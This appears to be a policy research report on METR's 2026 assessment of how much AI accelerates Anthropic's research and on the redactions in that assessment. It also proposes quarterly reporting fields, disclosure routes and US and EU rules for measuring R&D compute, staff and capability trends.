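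Repeated publication is the hardest thing to secure. AI21 Labs published its training compute one year and withheld it the next, and Anthropic could likewise stop publishing its share of AI-led work. Anthropic's compute allocation figures so far cover a single week in July, and no second measurement appears to have followed by early December.

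## METR's study inside Anthropic, August to November 2026

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal records to judge how much AI was speeding up its research, although no reporting law required it to. METR published its assessment on 5 November. It is the closest anyone has come to an attribution study of a leading developer using the developer's own data. METR saw much of the data that outsiders lack, but the published assessment included only part of the evidence for its conclusions.

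### Eleven weeks of access

METR's study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

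Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received. The list includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each, scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up work, and forecasts for a future model.

METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR still got more access than it expected.

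METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether a finding depended heavily on it. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

An earlier METR review had stricter formal terms. Anthropic could have vetoed it altogether but redacted nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had much less raw data to reveal.

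### From benchmark scores to a factor of 1.9

METR's main public measurement compares how fast Anthropic's models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose before and after October 2025. METR dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most employees, which put them on the same timeline as released ones. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

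Mowshowitz writes that the unreleased models raised the estimate from the roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. The later internal models also make a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and progress otherwise continuing at its old rate.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
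| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. One assumption is how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. When a model's score rises from 80% to 90%, the gain in ability depends on how much harder the newly solved tasks were than the rest. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption moves the result anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and that METR found most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

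METR suggests two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers' models is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The baseline is also a problem because Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which makes any later increase look larger.

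METR's overall figure of about 2 is a judgement based partly on the redacted evidence, and most but not all of the team agreed with it. It applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that condition and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

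### Ruling out larger training runs

METR also had to check whether training compute had started to grow faster. It had Anthropic's internal figures, and Lorica reports that METR was confident faster compute growth did not explain the acceleration. The public accounts of the assessment give no growth rates, so readers can't repeat the check.

A rough calculation shows why the conclusion is plausible. Greenblatt guesses that larger training runs supply a third of AI progress and better methods supply the rest. If methods kept improving at the same pace, doubling the overall pace of progress would require larger runs to contribute four times as much. A developer that had been tripling its training compute every year would have to increase it 81-fold in a year. Anthropic's spending on compute of all kinds grew 3.8-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

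This rules out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute used for experiments, which can grow quickly while final runs stay on trend.

### The estimate that AI accounts for 80%

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

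Readers cannot follow the reasoning behind the 80%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

Some of the interview and survey evidence is public. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days, but now test many more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

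Taken literally, the poll result implies a larger speed-up than METR found. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, staff working 12 times as fast would improve methods 3.9 times as fast. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs and that part continues at its old pace, overall progress would be about three times as fast, at the top of the range METR considers plausible.

Cotra addresses the same question by working backward from a doubled pace of overall progress to the researcher productivity it would require. To double that pace, AI must more than double the rate at which methods improve, because it leaves the growth of training runs unchanged. Cotra assumes methods improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, researchers must then be four to nine times as productive, the square of that range. Faster progress also uses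 up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten.

That is close to the employees' own figure of 12, but the agreement is only weak evidence for either number. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends on the assumption that compute did not also start growing faster. If R&D compute had grown in step with researchers' productivity, a methods speed-up of two to three times would require researchers to be only two to three times as productive.

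Large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than coding agents or research budgets, may explain why Anthropic's models began improving faster. After METR's assessment came out, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a forum thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Improvement in Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, and then by a similar amount. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

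This fits METR's view that non-AI factors were important in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with the view that AI is the main cause now, unless the redacted evidence is weaker than METR thinks. Even OpenAI's earlier speed-up has no single established cause. Epoch AI cautions that several changes came within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute for running models. Scores from 2027 might help identify the cause at Anthropic, since a one-time change in training would leave the company on a steady new trend, while AI that keeps getting better at research should make the trend steeper.

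### What Anthropic redacted

METR's report has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some entries are vague, because a clear description would itself have revealed what Anthropic wanted to protect. Cotra and Mowshowitz identify three main redactions:

- most of the evidence of acceleration other than AECI
- the reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause
- the analysis of possible bottlenecks

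The next table matches what METR reviewed, and what became public, with the five inputs and the outcome that an attribution study needs.

| What a study needs | What METR reviewed | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Final-run compute | Training compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning | The conclusion that faster growth does not explain the acceleration |
| R&D compute, split by use | Evidence on bottlenecks; a full split is not mentioned | The conclusion that METR found no clear bottleneck for the next year |
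| Research staff | Headcount | One researcher's view that hiring mattered most |
| Research spending | Not mentioned | Nothing |
| AI use in research | Usage data, surveys and Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up | The poll average, interview remarks and the 80% estimate |
| Dated capability scores | Scores and dates for released and unreleased models | The AECI trend, including unreleased models |

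Readers learned most about the outcome. For the inputs, they mostly got METR's conclusions without the figures they would need to divide the acceleration among its causes. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

Publishing everything might still not have produced agreement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. But publication would at least have let other researchers try different assumptions, as METR did with the benchmark scores.

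The UK Parliament has also failed to get the evidence so far. The House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December, writing that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but not to withhold it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December.

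### Two versions of the August risk report

With its access, METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written privately about whether AI had made its research twice as fast. Doubling matters because, as Cotra describes it, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if the change is plausibly due to AI and not to compute or other inputs.

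| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Has the speed-up reached 2? | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Central estimate just below 2 |
| Uncertainty | Less evident | The estimate is more likely too high than too low, but exceeding 2 overall is plausible |

Brinsa, who describes both versions, reports that METR used figures in the private one to calculate an implied acceleration of 1.97 from a leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

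The public wording was true, but it would have been equally true of a speed-up of 1.4 as of 1.97. The uncertainty is so large that 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same, yet they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Reporting a range would have avoided the problem.

The two figures of about 2 also measure different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the public report as comparing the speed of research with what it would be without AI. METR's figure of 1.9 measures progress now relative to progress before October 2025, so it includes the effects of hiring, compute and everything else that changed. If AI's help only made up for ideas becoming harder to find, a developer could have a first figure of 2 and a second of 1.

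In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had earlier found that the evidence in the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey had a small sample and imprecise questions. Six months later, METR instead criticised how the public version summarised the evidence.

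### Tadepalli's argument about R&D compute

Tadepalli made the most direct challenge to METR's 80% figure on 28 November. If AI lets researchers produce and code more ideas, they need more compute to test them, so Anthropic had a strong reason to expand R&D compute at the same time. Tadepalli argues that some of the acceleration credited to AI therefore came from the extra compute.

The missing figure enters at the second term of the accounting formula, here with Greenblatt's exponents:

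speed-up = (gain in research labour)^0.55 × (gain in R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. Each extra unit of compute is then worth more, because researchers have more ideas to test with it. If the price of compute stays constant and the developer cares only about the value of faster progress, it should use K times as much compute too. Research then goes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, labour contributes 55% of the combined effect and compute 45%.

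Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% to AI and 36% to R&D compute. The other 20%, which METR did not attribute to AI, is unchanged. The table shows the two possibilities for a doubling in the pace of progress.

| | R&D compute did not respond to AI | R&D compute grew in step with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in labour from AI | 2.74 times | 1.74 times |
| Gain in R&D compute | None | 1.74 times |
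| Factor from AI's labour | 1.74 | 1.36 |
| Factor from R&D compute | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Factor from other causes | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Total speed-up | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| AI's share | 80% | 44% |

The observed doubling fits both columns. METR's finding on training compute doesn't show which is right, because the relevant figure is for experiment compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, lists only one other METR statement that Tadepalli found on the subject, that METR expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next 12 months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can simply add more. One researcher METR interviewed had also named compute and ideas as what now limited their work.

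### How well the argument holds up

Tadepalli infers the growth in R&D compute from what a company ought to do and has no measurement of what Anthropic did. METR saw internal data before it chose 80%. METR may already have counted that growth among the other causes, in which case Tadepalli subtracts it twice. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders can't check this. Neither METR nor Anthropic appears to have published a reply by early December.

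The assumption that compute has a constant price is also doubtful, as Tadepalli concedes. A developer that wants more R&D compute has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers. Anthropic relied heavily on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, which suggests that extra capacity was expensive. When the cost of extra compute rises as a developer uses more, the developer adds less of it, and AI's share of the acceleration goes up.

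According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5 times with each doubling of R&D compute. The formula gives almost the same number, 2.4, if the 80% means AI's share of the combined effect of AI and compute. That would be an extreme increase, so the claim that compute deserves substantial credit is fairly robust. But an increase of only about 15% with each doubling would be enough for AI to account for half of the whole acceleration, so the claim that its share is below half is not robust.

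Anthropic might also have been slow to adjust how it divided its compute. Tadepalli doubts this, since that decision is one of a frontier developer's main concerns. AI would supply 80% of the combined effect only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. It would supply more than half of the whole acceleration if Anthropic had made less than about three quarters of the adjustment.

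AI's estimated share could rise or fall depending on the exponents for labour and compute. With 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute, it would be 72%. Tadepalli objects that developers spend more on R&D compute than on staff, which suggests that compute should have a higher exponent. If compute is 60% of the research budget and the exponents match the budget shares, AI's share drops to 32%.

A more basic problem is that R&D compute was also growing before October 2025, when METR's analysis treats the rate of progress as constant. That growth may have only offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If so, only growth above the earlier trend can help explain the acceleration, and a large increase in Anthropic's compute bill is not enough to support Tadepalli's view.

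Even if Tadepalli is right about the compute, METR's 80% could be correct as a measure of AI's contribution that includes the compute Anthropic added because of AI. The smaller share is a better guide to the effect of limiting R&D compute, and Tadepalli thinks the argument favours such limits. In the right-hand column of the table, holding R&D compute to its old path would reduce the speed-up from 2.0 to about 1.56.

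### The figures that would settle it

An outsider would mainly need quarterly figures for Anthropic's R&D compute since March 2024, when METR's baseline begins. The figures would have to be in operations or standardised chip-hours, because spending also changes with prices. They would also have to exclude compute used to run AI research agents, which should be counted as labour in this calculation.

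Researchers could use that series to test Tadepalli's claim by comparing R&D compute with its old trend. If other causes supply 20% of a doubling and Greenblatt's exponents are right, AI's share falls below half once R&D compute is more than about 1.6 times what the old trend would have produced. For example, if R&D compute grew 3.8-fold in the year to October 2026, Tadepalli would be right if it had previously been growing less than about 2.4-fold a year. The cut-off would be 2.0 times the old trend if the exponent on compute is 0.3, and 1.3 times if it is 0.7.

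Two other figures would help check the result. One is the number of researchers over the same period, which would show how much of the remaining 20% came from hiring. The other is a measure, better than an emoji poll, of how much AI raises researchers' productivity. In the worked example, that gain is 2.74 if R&D compute did not respond to AI and 1.74 if it did, and a careful experiment with Anthropic's staff might detect the difference.

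## How confidential reports could become research data

A developer that reported about a dozen numbers each quarter could supply most of the figures missing from the dispute over how much of Anthropic's speed-up is due to AI. No government or research group appears to have proposed exactly this set of numbers. The specification below draws on the measures that Chan, Charnock, Dean and their co-authors suggested, and includes only those the accounting formula uses.

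### The smallest useful return

A return is a form that a company files at regular intervals. This one would have six fields.

| Field | Unit | What counts | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | H100-hours | Trial runs, abandoned runs, evaluations and other research computing | Quarterly |
| Compute for final runs | H100-hours, plus total operations for each finished model | All training, and generation of training data, for models meant for customers or general internal use | Quarterly |
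| Compute for internal AI use | H100-hours | Running models that write code, plan experiments or do other research work | Quarterly |
| Research staff | Full-time equivalents, averaged over the quarter | People who mainly build, train or test models, with contractors listed separately | Quarterly |
| Research spending | US dollars | Separate lines for compute, cash pay, share-based pay and other costs | Quarterly |
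| Scores of the best internal model | Score on a fixed set of tests | The strongest model that most research staff can use, with the date they got it | Quarterly, and at each major new model |

An H100-hour is one hour on an Nvidia H100 chip or the equivalent on another chip, and the company would have to state its conversion ratios. Unlike a count of operations, a total in H100-hours doesn't double when a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training on the same chips. The total operations for each finished model are still useful, because they measure how much training compute it took to reach a given score.

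The boundaries between the compute fields need firm rules. If an AI agent launches an experiment, the compute that runs the agent counts as internal AI use and the rest counts as part of the experiment. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning count as training. If they counted as internal AI use, a developer that did more reinforcement learning would appear to have added AI researchers.

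A developer may not know while training a model whether it will finish it, so it would have to classify each run by its purpose and correct earlier reports if it abandoned the run. When a developer changes tests because its models are close to the maximum score, it should run both the old and new tests on the same few models so that researchers can link the two series of scores.

The return has no field for how much AI raises researchers' productivity, because companies have no common way to measure it. Compute for internal AI use at least shows how quickly AI labour is growing.

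The first return should also cover earlier quarters, ideally back to the start of 2024. A series that began in 2027 could not test Tadepalli's argument and would have no baseline from when AI did little of the research.

### Which existing reports could carry the fields

California's quarterly internal-use summary is the best place for all six fields, because it covers unreleased models and the law does not list what it must contain. A developer could add the figures voluntarily next quarter. The legislature would probably have to amend SB 53 to make them compulsory, because the summaries concern catastrophic risk and a headcount has little to do with that. The state's November recommendation on transparency about automated AI research offers an opportunity to make that change.

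The EU's records suit only some of the fields. The Model Documentation Form already includes total training compute. The Model Report, which signatories of the Code write, could include test scores. It could also list the compute for internal AI use alongside its description of how a model helps to develop others. Experiments fit less well because the EU organises its records by model, so a company with three models would have to enter the same quarter's experiments three times or divide them up arbitrarily.

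Data on research staff and spending do not fit easily into the EU documents. The Commission can amend Annex XI without a new law to keep up with technological developments, but the annex is for describing a model, and that description would hardly include a company's staff or spending.

In June, OpenAI published a blueprint that would write SB 53 and similar laws in other states into federal law and then override the state laws (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Under such a law, a federal agency would be a better recipient for the return than California.

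### Routes to release

Filing the return would only give officials the data. The figures could then reach researchers in several ways.

| Route | What becomes public | Enough for the accounting formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Each company's figures, perhaps a year late | Yes, but late |
| Index | Each company's growth since a base quarter | Yes |
| Industry total | One combined figure | Only for the industry as a whole |
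| Secure access | Findings that pass a confidentiality check | Yes, for approved researchers |
| Independent evaluators | The evaluator's findings | Yes for the evaluator; for readers it depends on the terms |

Delaying publication protects companies because their plans become less sensitive once they have carried them out. A rival would be much more interested in a training run while it is under way than a year after the model's release. With a one-year delay, figures for the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's models began to improve faster, would come out at the end of 2026. Figures for the third quarter of 2026 would come out in autumn 2027, perhaps too late for decisions about how fast AI research should go.

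An index hides the absolute amounts and keeps almost everything an attribution study needs, because the formula uses only growth factors. But all the compute fields must share one base. The hypothetical developer's R&D compute, for example, went from 100 units to 300, and 150 of the 300 ran AI agents that did not exist before. If the company sets its first-quarter total at 100, it can publish 300 for the new total and 150 for the agents, and readers can see that everything else grew by a factor of 1.5. If it indexed each field separately, it could not index the agents' compute, because that started at zero.

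One leak can reveal all the figures behind an index. A competitor that learned the true figure for one quarter, for example from a stock-market filing, could use the index to calculate the figure for every other quarter.

Secure access lets researchers use the absolute values, but a published finding can reveal its inputs. If a study reports that compute sped up a company's research by a factor of 1.64, and reports using an exponent of 0.45, anyone can work out that the company's compute tripled. The people who check results before release would have to decide whether to allow growth rates for named companies. If they don't, researchers could publish only broad ranges or industry-wide findings.

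Independent evaluators also face the question of which confidential figures they may publish, as METR did when Anthropic redacted its evidence. An evaluator and a company could agree beforehand on figures that the evaluator may always publish, such as the growth in R&D compute and research staff. Unlike outside readers, an evaluator can also check a company's index against its records.

A combination of three steps would probably work best. Developers could publish an index after two or three quarters, evaluators could verify it, and approved researchers could use the underlying absolute values to test other assumptions.

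### Why totals are risky when few developers report

An industry total can let one company closely estimate another's compute, even though it names no company. Suppose developers A, B, C and D report 50, 40, 6 and 4 units of R&D compute, and the government publishes only the total of 100. B can subtract its own 40 and learn that the other three used 60 between them. B then knows that A used at most 60, which is 20% above A's true figure.

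Under a standard test called the p-percent rule, statistical agencies withhold a total if the second-largest company could use it to estimate the largest company's figure to within a set percentage. Here, B can subtract its own 40 from the total of 100 and learn that A used at most 60, which is 20% above A's actual 50. The total therefore passes a rule that requires a 15% margin and fails one that requires 25%. A and D can make only less accurate estimates. A learns that B used at most 50, which is 25% too high, and D learns that A used at most 96.

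Outside information makes publishing the total riskier. If public estimates show that C and D used at least 8 units together, B can lower its upper bound for A to 52, which is 4% above the true figure. Repeated totals also reveal growth. If the total rises to 130 and B's use rises to 50, B knows that the others' combined use rose from 60 to 80, and A probably accounts for most of that growth.

Adding small companies hardly helps. Ten start-ups with 0.2 units each would raise B's margin of error from 20% to 24%, still short of 25%.

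Rounding the total protects A's figure better. If the government rounds to the nearest ten, B knows only that the total lies between 95 and 105, so B's upper limit for A rises to 65 units, 30% above the true figure of 50. Researchers would lose little, because if the total doubled from 100 to 200 and the government rounded both figures, they would still know that it had grown by a factor of between 1.86 and 2.16. But if B also knew that C and D together used at least 8 units, its upper limit for A would fall to 57. That is only 14% above the true figure, so the total would fail even the 15% rule.

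A total is also of little use for studying a particular company. It could help explain METR's speed-up of 1.4 for all developers but would help little in explaining the 1.9 for Anthropic.

### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data held by online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge.

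If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. An objection must propose another way to provide the data. The detailed rules, which took effect on 29 October 2025, allow regulators to require researchers to work in a secure computing environment.

The most useful feature for AI research is that researchers get the data from the company rather than a government file, so they can ask for records that no official form covers. A similar right for AI would let them request data on R&D compute, even though the EU's documentation has no field for it.

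The Act itself can't provide this because it only covers research into the risks platforms pose to society and what they do about them. Even if the Commission treated a chatbot as a search engine, the developer's research budget would be hard to fit within that scope.

The EU would have to add a similar right to the AI Act and accept the causes of AI progress as a research subject. It would also have to decide who approves applicants. The AI Office could approve them with advice from the scientific panel, whose members would be well placed to judge whether a study needs the data. The law would need an explicit exception to the AI Act's confidentiality rules for figures from the office's own files, and it would have to require companies to keep the underlying records for several years.

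### The secure US centres for business statistics

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are secure facilities, many of them at universities, where approved researchers analyse confidential records from the Census Bureau and other agencies. Economists have studied individual businesses this way for decades. Researchers submit a proposal, pass a background check and swear to protect the data for life. Anyone who breaks that oath risks up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The records stay inside the system, and officials check every result before the researcher may take it out.

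The law also forbids the Census Bureau from using a company's answers for anything except statistics, so a company can report a large increase in research compute without fearing that a regulator will use the answer against it. The EU and California send their reports to the bodies that supervise developers or respond to incidents, so companies have more reason to be guarded.

The Census Bureau already asks companies for their research spending and staff in its annual survey of business research and development. To cover AI developers properly, the survey would need questions on compute and model scores, and it would have to run quarterly for those companies. It would also need separate figures for AI, because the research budget of a company like Google covers many other things.

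The harder problem is that there are so few developers. The centres' confidentiality checks work well for studies of thousands of businesses, where no single company has much effect on the result. A study of four developers might fail almost any check. The Bureau would need special rules, such as allowing growth rates to be published after a delay or requiring each company's consent. It would also have no data on developers that do all their research abroad.

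### What the US proposals of 2026 would collect

Several proposals in Congress could create the return or something close to it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California could still add its own fields. The comparison mentions no requirement to report R&D compute, research staff or research spending.

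Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes close to providing one data field. It counts companies as large frontier developers if, over the previous 36 months, they had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

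The bill defines development spending as money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. This would avoid some of the accounting changes that complicate Anthropic's filing. Companies near a threshold would have to recalculate their total every month. But the annual registration statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not spending, so as with California's compute threshold, companies would calculate the figure without having to report it.

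The bill's transparency report has no compute figure either, and its quarterly summaries concern catastrophic risk from internal use, much like California's. It does go further than California in other ways:

- Companies would have to send the Commerce Department unredacted copies of the documents they publish with redactions.
- The department could set formats for the reports, which would make them easier to compare.
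- Very large developers would have to give licensed evaluators timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

The evaluators would report at least every six months on whether the developer manages catastrophic risk adequately. Congress would have to expand their task to include the causes of AI progress before they could do an attribution study.

The department could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it, so more of the best models could fall below it over time, as they could with California's fixed threshold.

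The SAFE AI Act would give the government the strongest reason to collect these data. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the outline, released on 19 November, only in general terms, citing measures such as safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency. Hashim and colleagues found a more specific provision in the draft that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models".

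CAISI would have to measure inputs to enforce a limit on them, and compute for experiments would be an obvious one to measure. The draft would also place government evaluators inside companies, where they could check the figures. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even a law passed in early 2027 would produce little data before the second half of 2028.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing system in which developers need approval before they release a model. An application could include the model's training compute and scores. But if applications were the only source, there would be no record of models that a company kept for internal use.

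A bill from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan directly addresses AI's role in research. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, says federal evaluators could request developers' own metrics, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review and the methods behind them. The methods would help officials tell whether two companies' figures are comparable. Evaluators would have this power under testing agreements between companies and the government, so a developer without an agreement might not have to answer.

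Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford proposed disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as enforcer (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 24 September 2026). The FTC can already order companies, under a separate power, to file reports for its studies. It used this power in 2024 to examine partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and published a staff report the next year. It could in principle order a one-off version of the return without a new law, though one set of answers would have to cover many past quarters to be useful.

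The proposal closest to the return comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August, would require companies to file confidential quarterly reports on the automation of AI research, based on auditable metrics. Companies would report material changes within four business days, and the government would publish an annual aggregate report. ARI's proposals were still under discussion in October, when DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) described an ARI framework to give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models.

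The August blueprint would cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent $100 million on training in the past year. ARI intends these thresholds to cover only a handful of developers, so the annual report would run into the problem of developers A and B. The government could publish growth rates or rounded totals, but the companies' filings would be far more useful to researchers if the law also provided for secure access to them.

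Other groups want more of this information made public. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests disclosure in five categories, including how well AI can automate particular research tasks and how far each company has progressed in automating its research.

The nearest deadline is 31 December. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by then. Auditors who can already see a company's records could check an R&D compute index at little extra cost, if their contracts cover it.

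### Objections

The concern that publishing this data would help competitors is reasonable for the split of compute between experiments, final runs and AI agents, and even more so for scores of unreleased models. It is less convincing for total R&D compute, which MiniMax and Z.ai published before their stock-market listings. A delayed index would hide most of what a rival could act on, and the more sensitive fields could have a longer delay.

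A single government file describing every leading developer's research capacity and best unreleased models would be an attractive target for foreign spies, even though the return contains no weights, code, training methods or data centre locations. The approach in Article 40 reduces that risk because each company keeps its own data until a researcher has permission to use it.

Competitors that exchange current information about costs and capacity can break US antitrust law. Until 2023, US authorities had guidance describing exchanges they would normally not challenge. It covered health care, but other industries also relied on it. Under the guidance, a third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic needed at least five contributors, with none supplying more than 25% of it. The four developers in the example would have failed both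 the five-contributor minimum and the 25% limit.

A legal duty to report to the government is much safer under antitrust law than a private exchange, because the companies have not agreed anything with each other. Having officials write the definitions is safer for the same reason. Congress could also add explicit safeguards. A July bill (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) would let AI companies share information about security threats and includes protection against anti-competitive behaviour.

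Companies already track their payroll and computing bills, so most of the work of reporting would be classifying computing jobs. The official estimate for the 2024 federal proposal implies 333 hours of work a year. Ten times that, at an assumed $200 an hour, would cost about $670,000. A company at FRONTIER's lower spending threshold spends an average of $333 million a year on AI development, so reporting would add about 0.2%. Most of these proposals would exempt smaller developers.

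The most serious objection is that developers could game the definitions. The developer that went from 100 units to 300 could hide AI's contribution by classifying its agents' compute as experiments. A company that fears regulation might do this, while one that wants to impress investors might exaggerate what its agents do.

A company's total compute figure is harder to manipulate than its breakdown by category, because an auditor can compare the total with chip purchases and cloud bills. To check the breakdown, auditors could draw a random sample of jobs from the company's logs and classify them independently. If a company changed its reporting method, it could publish figures under both the old and new methods for a year, so that researchers could distinguish the effect of the new method from a real change in compute use.

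Regulation would give companies more reason to relabel experiments as safety work. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes giving companies incentives to move resources to new applications, safety or resilience when automated research crosses a danger threshold. The SAFE draft would allow outright limits on inputs. Under either proposal, a company could avoid changing anything by relabelling its experiments. Companies would not have that incentive if the figures were collected only for statistics, but regulators could not then use the figures to enforce a limit.
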